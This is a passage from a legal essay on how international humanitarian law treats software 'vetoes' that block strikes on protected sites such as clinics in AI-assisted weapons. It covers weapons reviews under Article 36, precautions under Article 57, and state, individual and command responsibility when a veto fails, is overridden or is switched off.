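An advocate of vetoes could go further by pointing out that Article 57 is part of the Protocol. If firing a missile into a town without an available veto would sometimes breach Article 57, the Protocol prohibits using that missile in some circumstances, and Article 36 requires the reviewers to determine this.

The argument is sound, but it usually supports restricting a weapon rather than rejecting it. The same missile may be lawful against a warship at sea or tanks in an empty desert. Reviewers could approve it for those targets and allow its use in towns only after planners had run a separate check. They could also withhold approval for use in towns until engineers had built a veto into the missile.

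Refusal would make sense if the missile had no lawful normal use without a veto. If it chose its own aim point among several buildings, and did so too unreliably for anyone to direct it at a specific military objective, it would fail under the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A good enough veto might allow it to pass. How good the veto would have to be is a matter of judgement. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, note that the law of war sets no maximum failure rate for weapons.

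Their report draws on a workshop of 27 legal experts that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held in November 2022. The participants disagreed about fail-safes and other safeguards that only designers can add. Some argued that states developing autonomous weapons must choose designs that let users take precautions, and in particular cancel or suspend an attack. Others classed such safeguards as characteristics that a commander considers when choosing between weapons, not as feasible precautions. On that view, an autonomous weapon without a fail-safe may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

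Treating safeguards as characteristics fits the wording of Article 57 better, which puts the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack. But it leaves a gap, because a commander can't add software to a missile on the night of a strike, and the engineers who could have added it years earlier weren't planning an attack. A weapons review is the obvious place to deal with this, since Article 36 binds the state while the design can still change.

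Afina argues that reviewers should use that opportunity to identify the safeguards a system needs and work with its developers to build them in. One of her examples is a fail-safe for when the program's confidence in identifying a target falls below a set percentage. She also wants the commander to be able to see that confidence fall.

However, Buchan stresses that Article 36 requires a legal review, not an assessment of efficiency, ethics, policy or cost. Reviewers can restrict a missile if using it without a veto in a town would be unlawful, but they can't reject it merely because somebody could build a safer one. Markham and Schmitt found no duty to acquire better technology in Article 57, and Article 36 does not create one.

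### A recommended standard for reviews

Galliott and Scholz want their narrow veto to become a recommended standard in weapons reviews. Article 36 leaves the method of review to states, but Galliott and Scholz suggest that the ICRC should make an exception for the veto. They cite the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets. Its parties also reserved the right to reach an understanding about later inventions whenever someone made a "precise proposition", and Galliott and Scholz regard their veto as such a proposition. The precedent is appealing but has little legal force, because the parties only anticipated further agreements and did not specify what they would contain.

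Even a voluntary standard could change weapons reviews, because developers would have to explain to reviewers why a new missile had no veto. Their answers would gradually form a record of what vetoes cost, how much they weigh and how often they interfere with operations. If several armed forces adopted the standard, others would find it harder to argue that a veto was impracticable.

The main obstacle is that few states conduct reviews, and those that do rarely share the results. Galliott and Scholz also want states to share technical data and algorithms through the review process, which they say would reduce costs and expose the systems to countermeasures that improve their security. An enemy could study the shared code to find markings that fool it, so sharing helps only if engineers fix weaknesses faster than enemies exploit them. Buchan quotes a more modest proposal from France, that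 states exchange information on their review procedures and define best practices together. States could begin developing a recommendation on vetoes through that exchange without publishing code.

A standard might also encourage complacency. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that trying to make military AI "lawful by design" could lead states to rely too much on industry. If a veto became a selling point, a government might accept the manufacturer's test results instead of running its own tests. It would still have to find out whether the veto recognised clinics in the country where its forces expected to fight.

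### Updates and retraining

Software may change many times after reviewers approve it. Lawand says that an approved weapon needs a new review if it is modified or if new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan says that only a "material" change requires one. In his view, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, which Australia plans for autonomous weapons. Afina wants regular reviews because AI systems keep learning and changing.

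For a veto, adding a newly opened clinic to the map is ordinary use, and correcting a spelling mistake on the warning screen is trivial. Replacing the image-recognition model is clearly a material change. Retraining the model on pictures from another country probably is too, even if the engineers expect only improvements, because it may stop recognising something it used to recognise.

Reviewers should also treat a change to the blocking threshold as material, unless they have already approved a range of settings. On Lawand's approach, a rise in false blocks would call for another review even if the software had not changed. Such a rise could happen if, for example, the enemy started painting red crescents on arms stores.

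Removing a veto is a modification as well. If reviewers approved a missile for use in towns only because it would abort on detecting a hospital, their approval doesn't cover the same missile without that function.

A force might argue that it couldn't feasibly use a veto while an update was awaiting review. That argument is usually weak, because the force can still use the approved version. It is stronger if that version has a known serious fault, for example that it stopped recognising clinics when the air force changed its cameras. It is also stronger if the veto is completely new, because a state that has to review the veto under Article 36 can't be expected to break that rule to take an extra precaution under Article 57.

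Even then, the excuse should last only as long as a reasonable review takes. Buchan accepts that a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser, can conduct a review, although he doubts that either could properly assess complex AI in the field. An alert that leaves the decision to planners needs less scrutiny than a hard block in a missile. If a force at war had no particular doubt about a finished alert but left it waiting a year for review, it would struggle to argue that the alert was unavailable.

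Reviewers could also shorten the wait by approving a test for future updates. A new version might have to catch at least as many errors as the old one in a set of past target files, without blocking more lawful strikes. Only updates that failed the test or changed the veto's purpose would go back to the lawyers. The force would need to replace the files from time to time, because engineers could otherwise tune the software to them.

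### The review as evidence of what was feasible

Buchan sees a review partly as a way of advising commanders. In one of his examples, tests show that an armed driverless vehicle can tell combatants from civilians at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but is much less accurate at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewers give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions. A checklist for a veto could state which protected objects the veto recognises, in what light, at which setting, and how often it was wrong in tests. Participants in SIPRI's workshop thought that users of autonomous weapons should have similar information, including what affects the system, how they can interact with it and the risk that it will misidentify a target.

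After an attack, these findings could help show what had been feasible. Suppose reviewers had approved the check for planned strikes, and the rules of engagement required staff to run it before bombing any building in a town. The commander who struck the clinic without running it could hardly say that such checks were impracticable in general, because the force had judged them practicable for that kind of strike. The rule might be stricter than the law, so breaking it would not automatically breach Article 57. But the commander would need a reason specific to that day, such as a failed data link, to explain skipping the check.

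The findings could also support the commander. If tests had shown that most of the program's warnings in blowing dust were false, and the strike took place in a dust storm, giving its warning little weight would look more reasonable, especially if the commander had then tried another way of verifying the target.

A review kept at the defence ministry shows only what the ministry knew. To establish what the commander knew, a tribunal would need to see whether the findings had reached the rules of engagement, the training course or the briefing. A classified annex may not count as reasonably available to the commander, but a one-page summary held by the staff's legal adviser may well, since Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make such advisers available to commanders.

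Outsiders may have trouble getting any of this. Australia and the United States require their reviewers to keep permanent records, and Lawand reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests. But no state has to publish its findings, and access-to-information laws make exceptions for national security. A tribunal could count a refusal to produce a review against the state, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission did with Eritrea's missing evidence, though it might hesitate if the review revealed how to defeat the veto. A state that had never conducted a review would have nothing to produce. If it were a party to the Protocol, it would have breached Article 36, but that wouldn't prove that the commander had neglected a feasible precaution.

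## Who answers when a veto fails, is overridden or is switched off

After a strike on the clinic, the attacking state may have to answer for a breach of the Protocol, an officer for a war crime, and the officer's superiors for failing to prevent or punish that crime. Each requires different proof. Neglecting a feasible precaution breaches Article 57 but is not in itself a war crime, so a state can be responsible for the patients' deaths even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

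### What each kind of responsibility requires

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies these articles to military AI and finds that attribution is straightforward when a state's own forces carry out the attack. *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)* makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands".

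*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that the general rules of state responsibility require neither fault nor damage unless the broken obligation does. Article 57 comes close to requiring fault, because a state whose forces did everything feasible has not breached it. But if a clinic is hit, the patients' government doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hit it, or work out which of the many people involved was careless.

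A person commits a war crime only by doing something the law lists as a crime, with a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court's list is in Article 8 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, as set out in the ICRC's *Statute of the International Criminal Court*. It includes intentionally directing attacks against civilians, or against hospitals that are not military objectives. It also includes launching an attack knowing that the incidental harm would be "clearly excessive", but it does not include failing to take precautions.

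Article 30 in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person knows a fact if they are aware that it exists, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Article 85 of the Protocol has its own list of war crimes, which require the attacker to act "wilfully". The ICRC and the Yugoslavia tribunal interpret this as including recklessness, meaning that the attacker accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Bo and colleagues note that this interpretation is disputed, and that many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness. Neither treaty punishes ordinary negligence, though some countries' own laws do. A failure to take precautions may still help to prove at trial that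 a commander meant to hit civilians.

Superiors can be liable for failing to act. According to an ICRC factsheet, Article 87 of the Protocol obliges commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86 (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977), superiors may face "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude this, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing crimes.

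The Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I refers to any "breach" of the Protocol, so on its wording a superior who knowingly let staff habitually skip a required check could face discipline even if nobody had committed a war crime.

### Five outcomes in the clinic case

| What happened | The state | The officer who approved the strike | The officer's superiors |
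|---|---|---|---|
| The veto was silent and patients died | Responsible if the staff neglected other feasible checks | No war crime if the officer believed the building was an arms store | Rarely criminally liable, since no subordinate committed a crime |
| The officer overrode a block and patients died | Probably responsible, unless the officer had good grounds for discounting the warning | Guilty if the officer knew it was a working clinic; some courts may accept recklessness | Liable if they knew, or should have known, of such crimes and did nothing |
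| The officer overrode a block and the building held only rockets | In breach if the officer overrode without looking, but with no victims to compensate | No completed attack on a clinic | Little to answer for, unless careless overrides were routine |
| The veto blocked a lawful strike and the force's own troops died | No breach of Article 57; the families may have a claim under national law | No liability under the law of war | Possible discipline for installing or testing the veto badly |
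| The force never installed the veto, or switched it off, and patients died | Easier to hold responsible if someone switched it off without a reason | No war crime without a guilty state of mind | More likely to face discipline than prosecution |

### When the veto stays silent

Suppose the officer read the target file, saw that the check had raised no warning, and approved the strike. Whether a mistake was honest and whether it was reasonable matter at different points here, though lawyers often mention the two together.

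An officer who attacks a clinic in the sincere belief that it is an arms store is usually not guilty of the war crime of intentionally attacking it, even if the belief was careless. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element the crime requires. A court may still refuse to believe an officer whose story is absurd. For the state to escape responsibility under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the mistake must also be reasonable.

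Relying on the veto can be part of a reasonable decision. Bo and colleagues accept that nobody in a large force can know everything, and that users may assume a system's developers and testers acted in good faith. This reasoning supports an officer who used the veto in the conditions its reviewers had approved. An officer who used it at night, when the manual said it worked only by day, has a much weaker excuse. Bo and colleagues also say that using an autonomous weapon outside its approved conditions can be evidence of what the user knew or intended.

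The veto's silence still can't discharge the duty to verify, because a missing warning is only one piece of evidence. How much it should reassure the staff depends on how likely a mistake already seemed. The veto in the invented example catches three-quarters of mistaken strikes and wrongly blocks 5% of lawful ones. If an ordinary target has a 2% chance of being a mistake, silence reduces that to about 0.5%. But if an informant has reported ambulances and the staff think there is a 30% chance that the building is a clinic, silence reduces it only to about 10%.

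The veto may also not trigger because the program wasn't designed to detect what is there. A program that recognises hospitals won't warn anyone about a wedding in a courtyard. The drone's camera may also have failed, so the screen should distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "not checked".

In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro argues that military personnel should verify a machine's output as far as they can, and that its past reliability does not guarantee its future performance. He suggests comparing the output with other sources, such as satellite pictures or observers on the ground. For the clinic, one phone call to someone who knows the street may do more to meet the duty than running the same program again.

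Proving negligence may be difficult even where national law punishes it. Bo and colleagues explain that people tend to trust automated systems and stop monitoring them closely, and that a confusing screen or an opaque program may keep users from noticing a risk. These are real excuses for an officer, but poor ones for a state that knew about the problem and kept the same screen and training.

### When an officer overrides a correct warning

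In the second case, the check displays the ambulances and the crescent, the officer overrides the block, and the bomb kills patients. The officer can no longer claim that nobody warned that the building might be a clinic, but that warning does not amount to knowledge that it was one.

In 2004, the Yugoslavia tribunal addressed the mental element in the case of Pavle Strugar, a general on trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik. In the passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, it required a deliberate attack by someone who knew that the targets were civilians, or for whom it was "impossible not to know" this. With the invented figures, only about one block in four is correct, so an officer who had seen only the word "blocked" could plausibly say that such warnings were usually wrong. It would be much harder to say this after studying clear pictures of nurses carrying patients inside. What the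 officer saw is therefore better evidence of knowledge than the program's overall accuracy.

The outcome could depend on which court hears the case. Suppose the officer thought there was a fair chance of hitting a clinic and decided not to care. Under the Protocol, a court that accepts recklessness could convict. The International Criminal Court might acquit, because the officer neither meant to attack a clinic nor knew the building was one. It is unsettled whether that court would accept *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental criminal law that covers people who foresee a forbidden result and reconcile themselves to it.

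If the court requires actual knowledge, officers have an incentive to leave warnings unread, because one who dismisses them all may be legally safer than one who reads them carefully and makes a bad decision. Courts can reduce this problem by inferring knowledge from the circumstances, such as an officer's habit of closing the picture whenever it showed a red crescent. Armed forces can reduce it further by making it a disciplinary offence to lift a block without opening the evidence, whatever the building turns out to be.

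If the officer knew about both the patients and the rockets, the relevant crime may be the one about excessive harm. The prosecution would have to prove that the officer knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The software's warning would do little to prove this unless it included something like an estimate of how many people were inside.

### Reasons and records that could justify an override

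An officer has good grounds to override a veto when he has information the program lacked or misread, such as a report from observers who watched the enemy paint the crescent the previous night. If the building really is a clinic with rockets in it, the officer also needs to explain why it has lost its protection and why the expected harm is not excessive. A record of frequent errors by the program is a reason to check the target again, and it justifies proceeding only when nobody can check and the strike can't wait.

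The Cove proposes procedures for the opposite situation, in which AI recommends a strike and a commander has ninety seconds to decide. The operator would read out the recommendation, the program's confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second authority would have to approve strikes above a set level of civilian risk. A legal officer would ask five questions, the last being what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds.

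These procedures would suit an override. The officer would state what the warning showed, what contradicted it, and why the strike couldn't wait, and a second officer would have to agree. The force would save the footage and the reasons before the bomb fell, because an officer writing the next morning could easily make the reasons look better than they were. If there were only ninety seconds to decide, a voice recording would be more realistic than a form.

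A record of an override can't make an unlawful attack lawful, and it might count against the officer. If the log said "assessed as military" for forty overrides in a row, each made within three seconds, a tribunal would have good reason to think that nobody had assessed the targets. A superior who received those logs every week would also have trouble denying that they had information about what was happening.

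### When the override was right

If an officer overrides a machine's veto on striking a suspected clinic and the building held only rockets, the officer has not attacked a clinic. But if the officer didn't check the target first, the state may still have breached Article 57, because the rules on state responsibility do not require damage. A tribunal is unlikely to hear the case, since there are no victims and probably no claimant.

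In theory an officer could be guilty of an attempt. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who take a substantial step towards a crime that does not occur because of circumstances independent of their intentions. An officer who believed the building was full of patients, and bombed it for that reason, seems to fit that description even though there were only rockets inside. The officer's belief and motive would be very hard to prove without a message or recording in which the officer stated them.

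When an officer checks carefully and is right to override a veto, the record is mainly useful for showing that the program made a mistake. The force should give the case to its testers. It should not treat the officer's success as proof of good judgement. Most blocks may be false, in which case even a careless override would usually be right.

### When a false block costs soldiers their lives

In the fourth case, the veto wrongly blocks a strike on enemy rockets, and that night the enemy fires them and kills soldiers in a nearby camp. Failing to attack the enemy does not breach Article 57, and it is not a war crime.

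The enemy may have committed a war crime, however. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to misuse the distinctive emblems of the Geneva Conventions if death or serious injury results. If the rocket crew painted the red crescent to protect its weapons and the rockets then killed people, whoever ordered the painting could face prosecution. A prosecutor would have to show that the deaths resulted from the false emblem. The veto's log could help by showing that the crescent triggered the block.

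The soldiers' families would have to rely on national law. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq mistakenly fired on another British tank and killed two of its crew. Relatives and survivors sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence, arguing that it should have provided equipment to help crews recognise friendly tanks. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the claims go to trial. It would not extend the immunity for decisions in battle to decisions about equipment and training made well beforehand. By that reasoning, families could challenge a ministry that fitted a hard block without testing it properly. American law generally bars claims against the government for injuries connected with military service.

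An officer who lacked the authority to lift the block has done nothing wrong by leaving it in place, but one who had that authority and hesitated may face an inquiry. Officers would learn never to lift a block if they were punished only for wrong overrides, and to lift every block if they were punished only for hesitating. The fairest standard is whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, which is also the standard for commanders under Article 57.

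### When the veto is missing or switched off

In the fifth case, patients die because no check ran. If the force had a proven veto and an officer switched it off for no good reason, the state's breach is easier to establish than in any of the other cases, because the missing precaution can be identified, unlike in the Mekele award. If the government never bought the veto, the state probably committed no breach, since Article 57 does not require states to acquire technology.

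Criminal liability depends on why the veto was switched off. A technician who switched it off to repair a fault has committed no crime. But if an officer switched it off because it kept stopping attacks that the officer knew were aimed at clinics, that is strong evidence of intent.

There is a gap between those extremes. Suppose a commander turns off the veto because the warnings are tiresome, and a crew then bombs the clinic, sincerely believing it is an arms store. The crew lacks the mental state required for a war crime. Command responsibility under the Rome Statute requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not apply, and the commander's own conduct was negligent or reckless but not intentional. Some scholars have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate, but Bo and colleagues point out that a crime requires a mental state and that the Rome Statute applies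 only to natural persons. The suggestion works even less well for a veto that was switched off and did nothing.

The commander might instead be guilty by omission. The Protocol obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to. But the Rome Statute's drafters could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law contains one. Even where such a rule exists, the prosecution has to prove the required state of mind.

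Command responsibility does apply when subordinates commit crimes. A commander who should have known that a crew was deliberately bombing clinics, and who switched off the check that would have stopped them, would struggle to show that he had taken "all necessary and reasonable measures". Bo and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Buchan and Tsagourias, who think a commander could be negligent for failing to install a software update that he knew would make an autonomous weapon more accurate. The same reasoning would apply to an update that let a veto recognise field hospitals. For the honest crew and the impatient commander, though, the realistic sanctions are discipline, dismissal or a charge under national law.

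### Engineers, testers and people who set thresholds

The cause of a missed detection may be years old, such as a programmer's error or a tester's decision to skip pictures taken in haze. International criminal law could treat these people as accomplices only in unusual cases. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice must help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other tribunals have accepted knowledge that the help would assist a crime, provided the help had a substantial effect on the crime. An engineer who wanted the veto to work and made a mistake meets neither test.

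Another obstacle is that a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and an engineer may have written the code in peacetime. The connection is easier to show for someone who changes the software during the war. An officer could be an accomplice if he knows that a particular crew plans to bomb a district's clinics and raises the blocking threshold there to let the attacks through. A technician who raises it because staff complain about false blocks is at most negligent.

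The state's responsibility is broader. If a private contractor builds the veto on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, the contractor's conduct may count as the state's own. Otherwise the state answers only for its own failures, such as buying a defective program without reviewing it. Bo and colleagues also describe a responsibility to organise the chain of command so that someone is assigned each necessary task. For a veto, that would mean naming the people who approve thresholds, install updates and investigate missed detections.

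### Orders to lift a block

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and obedience is only a limited defence for carrying out unlawful ones. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the defence applies if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Australian law protects soldiers who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the order was unlawful. Walker-Munro says soldiers may normally presume that an order is lawful, but must ask for clarification if it is ambiguous.

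Suppose the commander orders a sergeant to lift the block on striking the clinic. The warning alone does not make the order manifestly unlawful, since the commander may have better information, but it gives the sergeant a reason to ask why. If the sergeant can see patients on the screen and the commander says only "do it anyway", the defence of superior orders becomes very weak. If the commander replies that a second drone has found nothing but crates, the sergeant can obey, and might be punishable for disobeying a lawful order if he or she still refused.

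The law of superior orders has no equivalent rules for software that refuses a lawful order. A program has no duty to obey, commits no offence by refusing and gains nothing from a defence. Legally, its refusal results from the instructions of the people who installed the veto and chose its settings. If a general orders every aircraft to carry a hard block and the block stops a colonel's strike, the general has imposed that limit. A technician who disables the block on the colonel's order, without permission from anyone senior enough, might be disobeying the general.

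### Whether a veto blurs blame

A veto could let everyone blame someone else. The officer can say that the program raised no warning, the contractor that officers are supposed to verify targets, and the ministry that it bought a tested product. Devitt fears instead that the public will want somebody to answer for dead civilians and the operator will take the blame, while the people who built and fielded the system escape it. She calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

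Devitt argues that people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene, and were free to decide. An officer barely meets these conditions if they override a correct veto after fifty false ones that day, with four seconds to decide and a superior shouting over the radio. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces often present civilian deaths as accidents or the work of a few bad individuals when the forces' own rules, training and procedures caused them. A veto would be another procedure that could cause such deaths.

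The best reply is that the veto keeps a log, where an investigator might once have had to rely on officers' memories of who saw what. The log can show when the check ran and in which version, what it displayed, who lifted the block and how long that person looked. The American and British governments have both told the Geneva talks that automatic recording could improve investigations of incidents involving autonomous weapons. The log could also help the officer with four seconds, by showing that the fifty earlier warnings were false and that the force had ignored complaints about them.

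Logs can show that a picture was on the screen but not whether the officer understood it. They also can't fully explain why a neural network missed a clinic, a difficulty that Bo and colleagues discuss for autonomous weapons in general. If the force keeps the footage and the exact version of the software, testers can at least run the check again and find which changes to the picture would have triggered a warning.

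Access to evidence may be the greater problem. Critics cited by Bo and colleagues say that armed forces' internal investigations often lack recordings, favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident in isolation. Outside investigators usually depend on the state's willingness to share its records, so even a perfect log does little for the patients' families if it is classified.

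### The incentive to keep no log

A commander who expects the log to become evidence may prefer not to have a veto. The log may contain a picture of the ambulances and the name of the person who dismissed it, whereas without a veto the strike on the clinic looks like an unlucky mistake. Governments have a similar motive. Zigane explains that states owe the basic rules of the law of war to all other states, so any state may invoke a breach, and that a state can be responsible for knowingly helping another to commit one. An ally that saw many careless overrides in the log and kept sending bombs would find it harder to plead ignorance.

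The obvious remedy is to require the force to record the evidence, the decision and the reasons for every planned strike, whether or not it uses a veto. The force could then no longer avoid keeping a record by leaving out the veto. Careful officers should want this too, since the record would be good protection against an unfair accusation.

Aviation safety investigations suggest another approach. After a crash, the US Air Force can hold a safety investigation to prevent further crashes, and it protects witnesses' confidential statements from use in disciplinary proceedings. A similar inquiry into missed detections and overrides might get more honest answers. It could not replace criminal investigation, because states must search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches. Prosecutors would therefore still need access to the underlying log, so some of the incentive to avoid logging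 would remain.

### Liability without fault

The most ambitious proposal would make states pay without proof of fault. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons, by analogy with tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. She argued that such weapons could do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be accountable for the harm. In 2022 she extended the idea to war in general, proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

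Liability based only on a veto's failure would have to be civil. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum guarantees for people in an enemy's hands, bars convictions "except on the basis of individual penal responsibility". Imprisoning an officer merely because a veto failed would violate that principle, but requiring the state to compensate victims' families would not.

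Under Crootof's broader version, the state in the clinic case would owe the families the same amount whether the veto was silent, overridden, switched off or never bought. The state would no longer save money by avoiding a veto, and it would owe less compensation overall if a veto prevented mistaken strikes. The log would matter less for compensation, so governments would have less reason to fear it, though officers would still worry about prosecution.

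Whether deployers should face strict liability is also an open question for civilian AI agents, according to Blycha, Myint and colleagues in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They warn that strict liability could deter people from using such agents unless there is a practical way to trace who is liable and to insure against the risk. Tracing and insurance are smaller problems for an army. The state is already responsible for everyone in its armed forces, so the families wouldn't have to identify the officer or the engineer, and a government can pay from taxes without buying insurance.

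The political difficulty is much greater, because states that fight often would pay the most and have little reason to agree. Some already make voluntary payments to civilians' families, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they don't admit liability and can stop at any time. Governments might also treat compensation as a price for killing civilians. Keeping the ordinary rules on war crimes and state responsibility in force would reduce that danger.

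Liability for war torts would also cover only some of the deaths. The attacker would pay for patients killed by its bomb, but not for townspeople killed by enemy rockets after the veto wrongly blocked a strike. A government that considered only what it would have to pay would therefore set the veto to block too often.
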